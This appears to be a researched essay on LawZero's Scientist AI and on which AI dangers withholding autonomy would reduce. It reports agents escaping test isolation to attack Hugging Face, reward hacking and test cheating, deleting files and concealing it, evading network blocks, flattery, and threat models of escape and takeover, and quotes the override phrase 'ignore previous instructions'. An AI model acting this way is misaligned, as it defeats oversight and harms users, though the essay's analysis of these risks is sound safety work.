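Contextualization also assumes that the predictor will learn to distinguish facts from claims. Most text outside mathematics and the formal sciences consists of people's claims, so the predictor would see few plain facts about, say, history or management, and it might learn to treat "X is true" as little more than "people say X". The team replies that one fact can explain many separate reports. If the compound really does relax arteries, that explains the articles by several laboratories, in different languages,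 as well as the patients' readings. They think experiments should confirm this, and propose testing whether the predictor's answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether they change when a statement of fact is reworded as a report that someone claimed it. They have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not supplied a finished program that does it.

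Two further conditions concern the world outside the predictor. First, the posterior must reflect the danger, because the theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates rather than by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign that a compound damages the liver, the predictor can satisfy the theorem and still help to hurt people. Second, harm must not build up across answers, because the guardrail evaluates each one separately. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold without any single answer looking risky. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need a way to ration risk across answers, and leave the details to later work.

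Researchers could test the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would show much less, because researchers can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. For C, they could test whether the signals that steer training, such as the gradients, also happen to identify harmful predictors. A weaker result holds even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then as safe as the posterior behind its guardrail. This result gives no protection at the finite amount of training a real developer can do.

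### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only danger that arises inside the predictor. The paper explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who put truthful answers to harmful use, attackers who craft misleading questions, and anyone who rigs the prior or the data. A group of predictors working together might behave differently from one alone, and the paper leaves that case for later work.

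The design offers some protection against attackers. The predictor would treat a hidden command such as "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, so the command would have little effect. Fornasiere and colleagues think access will need regulation to prevent misuse, though they hope that two limits might be enough for a public version. Users could ask only factual questions, and they could not ask how an agent would behave, because a question such as "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a disguised request for instructions. If applied strictly, the second limit would also block many legitimate economics and public health questions about how people behave.

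### What LawZero has built

Neither the March paper nor the July paper reports measurements from a working Scientist AI. LawZero's research page describes experiments on existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models processed one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance is common in training, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained. These results are useful for understanding today's systems, but the experiments did not test whether a disinterested predictor can be made.

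Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so its statements about performance are forecasts until then. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the July paper, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports this only in that moving closer to the posterior improves both. Such a predictor has to start from random parameters rather than from an existing language model, and nobody has shown that it would match an existing model for the same computing power.

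Money is less of an obstacle than it was. According to Be Giant, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* gives the initial sum as US$30 million, which roughly matches if the first figure is in Canadian dollars, and mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will go towards an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

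LawZero plans to go beyond a system that only answers questions. According to Be Giant, the predictor will first be used to monitor other companies' agents, such as those built on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that look too risky. The July press release also says that "agentic extensions" of Scientist AI are part of LawZero's current research. In such a system, the scaffold could pass an untrusted agent's proposals to the predictor, which could veto them. Autonomy in the system as a whole would then be acceptable, provided the part judging the risks had no goals.

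In the drug trial, an agent might propose dropping the lowest dose in week six, and the predictor would estimate the harm before the change was made. If the guardrail blocked the change, the agent could rephrase the proposal or break it into smaller steps until one version passed. The theorem gives no assurance in this case because it relies on dangerous errors being rare and on training not searching for them, while an agent that keeps trying does search for them.

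## Which dangers depend on autonomous action and which do not

Instead of trying to build a system without goals, a developer could take a model it already has, leave any goals in place and withhold autonomy, so that a person approves every action. The safety argument for this is mainly about loss of control:

1. To escape human control, an AI system has to pursue a goal through many steps.
2. Long-horizon autonomous action is what lets it take those steps.
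3. Withholding such action therefore removes most of the danger.

### Why escaping control takes many steps

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system could end up with a goal nobody intended. In goal misspecification, developers state the goal badly. If the company running the blood-pressure trial rewards an agent for a low average reading at the end, the agent can score well by getting the sickest patients to drop out. In goal misgeneralisation, developers state the goal correctly, but the network learns a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing. The difference appears only once people are using the system.

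Neither mistake is catastrophic in itself. Bengio and colleagues worry more about instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and gaining power, which help a system achieve almost any other goal. In the extreme case, a system takes over the mechanism that rewards it and then has a reason to stop people from taking it back. Stopping them would be a long project, because the system would need access to other computers, probably money, and a way to avoid detection while it got them.

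Requiring human approval for each step gives people many chances to notice a harmful plan. Suppose a plan takes 30 steps, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of recognising any given step as suspicious. If those chances are independent, the reviewer catches the plan with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A harmful plan with a single step gets past the same reviewer 90% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a capable system might make every step look routine, and a reviewer who has approved 20 harmless requests may stop reading them. Still, approval should help most against harms that take many steps.

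However, the system does not have to take the steps itself. People who routinely follow an adviser's recommendations carry out its plan, as the depositors did in the bank example. If a government trusted an oracle with a bad goal, the oracle could do a great deal of damage without operating a computer itself.

### What agents have done with autonomy

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test spent several days attacking Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. The incident strongly supports the claim that long-horizon autonomy lets agents take the steps that lead from a goal to harm. The agents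 were only trying to pass a test, but they had days to work on it together and no person had to approve what they did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) later reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

That case was extreme but not isolated. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

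Agents also misbehave on short tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

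Agents kept cheating even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

These were single programming problems, so a limit on long-horizon work would not have prevented the cheating. Some agents cheated without a bad example to follow. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Autonomy mattered because it let agents read and build on one another's work with no person checking it. The experiments may overstate how often this happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in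 most of them.

Some agents behave much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers a wider range of tasks. The tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

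OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, though both worked as agents. Training evidently matters a great deal, which weakens the case for withholding autonomy from the best-behaved models. But if the 0.8% rate carried over to ordinary work, a customer who gave an agent 100 independent tasks would have a 55% chance of at least one cheat. A clean record on one test also may not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

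### Whether models that only reason do the same

Reasoning training seems to be enough to produce some of this behaviour once a model has tools. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. The models had access to the computer that ran the game, whereas in a chat window they could only have suggested moves. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released without tools, tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. The later o3, which OpenAI had also trained to use tools, tried to do so in 88% of its runs.

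Other cheats need no tools. *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an article in The Next Web, describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a loophole that made the automated checker accept false solutions. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A model without tools could have done this kind of cheating too, because the text of a proof was enough to fool the checker. Reasoning training rewards models for satisfying checkers of this kind, so it gives them the same opportunity, though the immediate result is a false theorem rather than a break-in.

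Flattery, which alignment training can reward, doesn't need tools either. Bengio warns that a model can amplify a user's false belief, sometimes with tragic consequences. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports, including 328 of flattery, 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the reports, and one report can fall into several categories.

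In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, partly reproduced the result outside a company's production training. Ordinary safety training made Anthropic's models behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when acting as agents. Offering such a model only as a chatbot would prevent most of the damage, but the developer might never discover the fault.

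Withholding long-horizon autonomy therefore seems to remove most of the danger of losing control, provided that people examine what they approve and nobody else adds the scaffolding that would let the model act autonomously. It limits what a model's bad tendencies can do but doesn't remove the tendencies.

### Dangers that need only an answer

Someone planning a chemical or biological attack already has a goal and can do the physical work, so the model only has to supply expertise. The main protection is refusals and other safeguards, which an oracle would need as much as an agent does. An attacker can make repeated attempts to get around them. Gray Swan found that a single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

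Withholding autonomy does more against cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that real attacks chain together dozens of steps and take human experts hours, days or weeks. A criminal whose AI could only give advice would still have to carry out those steps, which limits how many targets one person can attack.

Cryptography is a harder case, because a mathematical discovery can be dangerous in itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard. With this attack, Claude Mythos Preview roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no users at risk.

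Mythos worked largely as an agent. Several copies collaborated for about 60 hours in a closed environment where they could run code and read published research. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. In a separate project, Mythos improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, with even less help. Over three days it received three substantive messages, all urging it to keep looking for something important. Anthropic's researchers then spent several hundred hours writing up the result and learning enough cryptography to check it.

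Requiring a person to approve each calculation would have made the HAWK search much slower, but the reviewer would have had no obvious reason to refuse any of them, because they were ordinary mathematics and only the result could do harm. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stressed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack extended well-known tools and invented no fundamentally new mathematics. A strong reasoning model working with a patient researcher might therefore have found the attack too, though nobody has run that comparison.

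A more serious case followed on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models worked alone for days or answered a researcher's questions. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They have restricted access to the findings, a precaution that would make just as much sense if a person had found the weaknesses without AI.

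The discovery also gives power to whoever knows about it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes such knowledge as "becoming the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. A company or government with a much better adviser than its rivals could gain similar advantages in weapons design, finance or political strategy. Withholding autonomy would preserve one old check on that power, because leaders would still need soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse. Autonomous agents could replace many of them.

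Manipulation through answers is the danger that human approval addresses least. If a chatbot gradually persuades a lonely user to distrust his family, he requests every reply himself, and the person who would have to notice the manipulation is the one being manipulated. Autonomy would let a system choose its targets and contact them unprompted, so withholding autonomy reduces the scale of manipulation. Protecting the people who already use the chatbot requires different training or a separate check on its answers, such as Scientist AI's guardrail.

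The table rates how much each danger would fall if a developer withheld autonomy and changed nothing else. The ratings are rough judgements based on the assumptions that people read what they approve and that nobody connects the model to their own scaffold.

| Danger | Fall in danger | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A system escapes human control by its own actions | Large | People carry out a harmful plan because they trust the adviser |
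| An agent deletes files or enters systems without permission | Large | A careless user approves the command |
| A model games an automated checker | Small | False proofs and faulty code still pass |
| A criminal uses AI for cyberattacks | Moderate | The criminal follows the model's advice by hand |
| A person gets help with a chemical or biological weapon | Small | The model can still supply the expertise |
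| A model finds a flaw in widely used cryptography | Small to moderate | The search is slower, but the result is just as dangerous |
| A model flatters or manipulates its users | Small | Every conversation is still an opportunity |
| Power concentrates in whoever has the best adviser | Small to moderate | Better strategy and secret knowledge, though people must carry out the plans |

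## How much science can be done without acting

Withholding autonomy would also slow science, because AI agents now do some of the research. The delay would vary widely between fields, depending mostly on how long a test takes compared with the time a person needs to approve it.

### Which stages need action

*Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (Gridach, Nanavati and colleagues, 2025) surveyed early research agents and divided their work into generating ideas, experimenting, analysing data and writing papers. It treated designing and running an experiment as one stage, but only running the experiment changes anything in the world. Coscientist, a 2023 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could design a chemical reaction and carry it out with laboratory robots. BioPlanner, from the same year, turned a scientist's goal into a protocol and left the laboratory work to people.

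The table follows the blood-pressure compound through six stages.

| Stage | Example | Does the model need to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Is the compound worth a trial? | No: it can suggest questions for the company to choose from |
| Forming hypotheses | The compound relaxes artery walls | No, if someone supplies recent papers and data |
| Proof or calculation | How many patients the trial needs | No for proofs and short sums; simulations need something to run code |
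| Designing experiments | Doses, patient groups, stopping rule | No |
| Running experiments | Giving the drug and measuring blood pressure | Yes, unless people do it |
| Interpreting results | Did the compound cause the fall? | No for a short set of results; large data sets need code |

Looking up data and running code are actions too, but a developer can allow them through narrow tools. In a test Anthropic describes, AI agents had to fetch virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable data sets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers added an ordinary program that retrieves sequences by fixed rules.

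So a model could contribute to every stage but one without acting much. However, scientists rarely go through the stages just once. They use each result to choose the next experiment, and the case for agents is strongest when that cycle has to repeat many times.

### Branwen's argument for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents are more intelligent than tools and more valuable to users. Most of the essay's examples predate large language models.

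The economic half of the argument is that people want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver who opens Google Maps, for example, wants to arrive. Having a person approve each step also limits how fast the process can go. If human review takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed. Companies therefore gain more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

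Keeping a person involved may not even make the process safer. In "advanced chess", people competed with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Branwen accepts that laws and fear of disaster may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue.

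The other half of the argument is that agents learn more. An agent can always just answer the question, as a tool would, so with enough experience to learn when acting is useless, it should do at least as well as the tool. Branwen thinks it will usually do better, because he defines actions broadly, to include almost any choice that affects what a system computes or learns. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard question. Training software can choose which examples the network trains on next and how far to adjust the parameters. Another AI can choose the network's design. A system can also request new data or experiment in the world.

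These choices matter because a system learns very little from most data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose, between 0 and 100 milligrams, at which the compound relaxes a tissue sample. Testing every dose in steps of 0.1 milligrams takes 1,000 tests. If the laboratory starts at 50 milligrams and halves the remaining range after each result, it needs only 10. In general, finding a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests when testing every step and about log₂(1/ε) when halving.

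Some skills barely appear in passive data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never came up in the human games.

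Branwen admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. But if agents are both smarter and more useful, companies that stick to tools will lose to those that don't.

### What it costs to keep a person in the loop

Branwen's idea of action is much broader than autonomous agency. It includes a network selecting what to focus on and training software picking the next example. These actions have no effect outside the developer's computers, and most proposals to withhold autonomy would allow them. AlphaGo's practice games, for example, changed only AlphaGo. Models are also trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so a model can learn by trial and error and still give its users only text. Scientist AI would give up more of the gains from this kind of training, because LawZero could not reward it for the results of its answers.

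A person can also run experiments that a model has chosen. In the dose example, the saving comes from picking the right ten doses, and a technician can test each one and type in the result. Nor does the model have to want any particular result. Statisticians have a standard way to rank experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty about a hypothesis M:

gain(e) = H(M) − E[H(M | result of e)].

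H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a hypothesis with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). E is the average over the possible results of experiment e. Suppose M, the claim that the compound relaxes artery walls, has a probability of 0.7. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time then has an expected gain of 0.46 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time has an expected gain of 0.02 bits. Software can calculate this from a predictor's probabilities, and nothing in the formula favours M being true.

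The formula doesn't determine which experiments are acceptable. The most informative test of a drug's toxicity might be to give patients an overdose. Someone still has to weigh the cost and the danger, and people would want to make that judgment even if the model could run the test itself.

The main loss from requiring human approval is time. If a test takes time t and approval takes time a, removing the approval step speeds up each cycle by a factor of (t + a)/t. For a week-long laboratory test with a one-day wait for approval, the factor is 8/7, or about 14% faster. For a one-second calculation with a one-minute wait, the factor is 61. Requiring approval therefore slows much of laboratory science only a little, but it greatly slows computational work, which includes most AI research.

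### Mathematics needs the least action

The best evidence that a model can do science by reasoning comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI tried at 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

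A single prompt means that nobody guided the model along the way, but the model may still have done more than think, because an agent can run code or search the literature many times after one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but doesn't list the model's tools. That average could reflect one long line of reasoning or many attempts in parallel. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model produced the rest.

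Still, Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computing is far too little for a huge team of agents. The kinds of results also suggest that the model relied mostly on reasoning. Computer searches are especially good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, and these made up only 21% of the results. Even if the model did run code, a sealed computer with a library of papers would probably have been enough. Mathematicians can check a finished proof without knowing how the model found it.

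Some of OpenAI's most famous results took more than its standard procedure. OpenAI did not use that procedure for one of the October papers, in which the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. That proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The computing power cost millions of dollars, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A rule that let one model think for hours but stopped agents from organising large joint projects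 might have delayed this proof, though nobody has tested whether a single model could have found it.

Mathematicians can also do some of the steps themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI staff worked manually with the company's models on ten problems from the First Proof challenge, and judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, the model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing, and people then used the model to help write the manuscripts.

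### Biology needs more

Mathematical results are unusually easy to check. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and four colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. An AI therefore can't generate a million drug candidates and learn within a day which ones work.

Slow tests make it easier to keep a person in charge. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch on to a target as many drugs do. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, in The Next Web, reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Such tests take weeks however good the software is, so spending a day reviewing the designs first would add little delay. It is less clear that the design work was done without agents, because Claude did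 it inside Claude Science, a research workbench that Research & Development World describes as having more than 60 databases and connectors, and an agent that assigns tasks to other agents.

Searching large databases is a harder case. Suppose 1,000 agents spend 20 hours searching DNA databases for enzymes that nobody has described. If each agent makes one query a minute, a person approving every query would face 1.2 million requests. It would be more practical to approve the whole search once and give the agents a read-only copy of the data. They would then have a good deal of autonomy but few affordances. Biologists would still have to test the agents' findings in a laboratory.

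### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Because biomedical tests are slow, a model could propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can check them, and the untested ones would pile up.

Mathematics has a similar problem, with proofs piling up that nobody has understood. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results. He expected uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, unless people were happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

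A policy that improved reasoning but withheld action would speed up the stages of research that are already ahead. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month. If AI raises its supply of new hypotheses from ten a month to twenty, the backlog grows by ten a month and the laboratory makes no more discoveries than before. It benefits only if the AI helps it choose better hypotheses to test. If one test in ten currently succeeds, better choices might raise that to three in ten, and perfect choices would raise it to ten in ten. To make more than ten discoveries a month, the laboratory would have to run more tests.

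Automated laboratories could speed up experiments without giving a model autonomy. Adaptyv has built one that turns a protein sequence into DNA instructions and runs the experiments much faster and more cheaply than people working by hand. Connecting an AI directly to such a laboratory would create a closed loop, in which each result feeds into the choice of the next experiment. Zitnik and colleagues want AI to keep reviewing hypotheses as results come in over days or months, but they would have scientists choose which experiments to pursue. In January 2026, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, similarly told customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal directly with the US drug regulator, according to Research & Development World.

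That choice could be easy to reverse. Adaptyv takes orders from people and from AI agents through the same platform, so a customer who tired of approving each batch could let the agent place the orders.

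## Whether planning skill is already latent agency

A customer who let a model place its own orders with Adaptyv would need to add only a little software, and the model itself would not change at all. If an adviser can become an agent that easily, a developer who leaves out agentic training may have withheld very little. The worry is that strong reasoning models have latent agency, an ability to act autonomously that nobody trained into them but that appears once someone adds a scaffold or a little further training. The argument has four steps:

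1. A model that reasons well can say what a competent agent would do next.
2. A scaffold can ask the model that question, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again.
3. The model and the scaffold together then act as a competent agent would.
4. Withholding agency from the model alone therefore withholds little.

Hardly anyone disputes step 2, which Bengio and colleagues accept even for their own non-agentic design. LawZero's researchers would defend against step 1 by blocking questions about what an expert would do in the user's position.

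Step 1 also demands more than it seems to, because an agent needs a good answer in every situation its earlier actions lead to, including those its own mistakes create. A model that writes a good protocol for the blood-pressure trial has given only one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected error ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability 0.99. If the model corrects none of its errors, it succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. A second model that makes errors at the same rate but corrects nine in ten has a 0.001 chance of a lasting error per step, so it succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or 90%. A test of single steps would give both models the same score.

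A model that has only learned to reason might be unable to recover from its own errors. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that long autonomous tasks depend on, and tests each with simple exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. The result is preliminary, and the correlation may only mean that both tests reflect general ability.

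### Turning answers into actions

Bengio and colleagues contrast a goal-directed chess program with a classifier, which only learns to predict labels. Critics reply that a developer could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality, then write a short program that lists the legal moves, has the classifier label each one and plays the best. The whole system would play to win even though the classifier only labels moves.

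This is a good objection to any rule that judges a network by what its outputs are called. But if someone changed "best" to "worst" in the short program, it would use the same classifier to choose losing moves. The aim therefore comes from the program, and the classifier only identifies which moves win. Training also rewards the classifier for matching its labels, however its outputs are used, so mislabelling a move to steer the game would not increase its reward. Step 4 is right about ability, but a developer who trains only the classifier may still have withheld a goal.

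A person can also act as the scaffold. Suppose the manager of the drug trial follows the model's protocol word for word. If the model writes the protocol only once, it can't respond to later results, so the protocol has to cover them in advance. With just two possible results a week, that would take 2^12, or 4,096, branches by the end of 12 weeks. The manager will more likely describe each week's results to the model and ask what to do, which is a slower version of the loop in step 2. The manager can refuse any instruction, but if they never do, their approval is only a formality.

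Stuart Armstrong took the argument further in *Tools want to become agents*. He imagined a user asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the user's staff. Armstrong argued that, for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this only implicitly, by having the user copy the tool's software into another system, or consult the tool so often and follow its advice so reliably that it is in effect already an agent.

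One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. Armstrong also described the tool as "motivated" to become an agent, a claim his argument neither depends on nor establishes. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, recommends routes without any stake in where the driver goes. The argument works better as a forecast of what users will choose, and that forecast has held up, since companies turned their chatbots into agents without needing a chatbot to suggest it.

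### Whether skill at long tasks brings goals with it

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a developer can build an AI that is good at long-horizon tasks but has no goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Long tasks in the real world keep producing surprises, and a system that changed its aim at each one would rarely finish. Soares concludes that being good at such tasks and wanting things in this sense are more or less the same thing.

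He adds that the system may not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting things like good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented contraception, which lets them have fewer children. A system that is very good at overcoming obstacles might treat anyone who tries to shut it down as "just another wrench" in its plans.

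Some later model behavior fits this account. In a hacking exercise described in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a bug in the test. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host computer, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason and given it tools for the exercise. But the model was not consistently good at getting round obstacles. It sometimes stuck with a failed strategy, and it completed only 2.5% of the professional challenges with 12 attempts at each.

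Later agents have been more resourceful. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), testers blocked agents' internet access during software repairs. One Gemini model disguised a request for outside code as traffic to the only address it was allowed to reach, and several models forged software packages that they could not download.

In all these cases, though, the goal came from the task. Suppose someone asks a model for the best way to get a rival's drug approved, and the next day asks for the best way to keep it off the market. If the model answers both questions equally well, it is reasoning about outcomes without favouring either one, and the goal comes from the person asking.

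A scaffold can supply a goal in the same way, usually as a few lines of text sent to the model with every call. Whoever runs the scaffold can read, change or delete those lines, or stop the loop. Nobody can reliably do the same with a goal that a network has learned in training. This reply is compatible with much of what Soares says. One commenter on Soares's post argued that wanting comes in degrees and that a model in a scaffold does want things. Safety depends on whether people can see what the system wants and change it.

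Researchers could check where a goal comes from by replacing the goal stated in the text with a different one, or with its opposite. Any aim that persists after the change probably comes from the model.

The reply has limits. Agents write notes and set subgoals for themselves, so after a few days the original lines may be a tiny part of what guides them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a simple assignment, but they worked out much of the attack in messages to one another. Training may also add goals that the scaffold's text does not mention. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. That is a reason to leave out agentic training, but reasoning training also rewards models for getting past obstacles.

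A later review of Soares's post suggests that even a system with long-term goals might be safe if it also cared enough about acting with integrity, or if developers could design its goals so that betrayal never looked attractive. The review's third option is to keep people in the loop, as the proposals to withhold autonomy would do.

### What early scaffolds added

Writing good plans was not enough to make GPT-4 a reliable agent when it was run in a simple loop, as it should have been if planning skill were already latent agency. Many people tried this in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to divide it into subtasks, search the web and save notes. Users complained that it repeated searches, lost track of the goal and seldom finished anything. These complaints were mostly anecdotes rather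 than measurements, but GPT-4 could write a sensible plan for many of the goals it failed to reach.

A year later, experiments on software repair gave firmer evidence. Each task presents a real fault in a program, and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. SWE-agent is a scaffold that lets the model choose its own commands, while Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, drafting several repairs and picking one. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless. The model evidently had the skill to make many repairs that it could not complete when it had to direct the work itself.

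GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on its scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compares GPT-4o's performance in five leading scaffolds on the same 300 repairs. GPT-4o solved 147 with the best scaffold, 184 with at least one of the five, and only 52 with each of the five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 repairs that GPT-4o solved only with other scaffolds than the best one as ability that a better scaffold could bring out. Some of them may have been luck, because a model run twice in the same scaffold does not solve exactly the same tasks.

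METR's 2024 test of o1-preview is closer to the proposal to withhold autonomy, because OpenAI had trained the model mainly to reason. METR put o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in a basic scaffold and gave them multi-step tasks in simulated computer environments. The models wrote sensible plans and good individual pieces of code, but they struggled to use tools and respond to the results. In the basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than the best public models.

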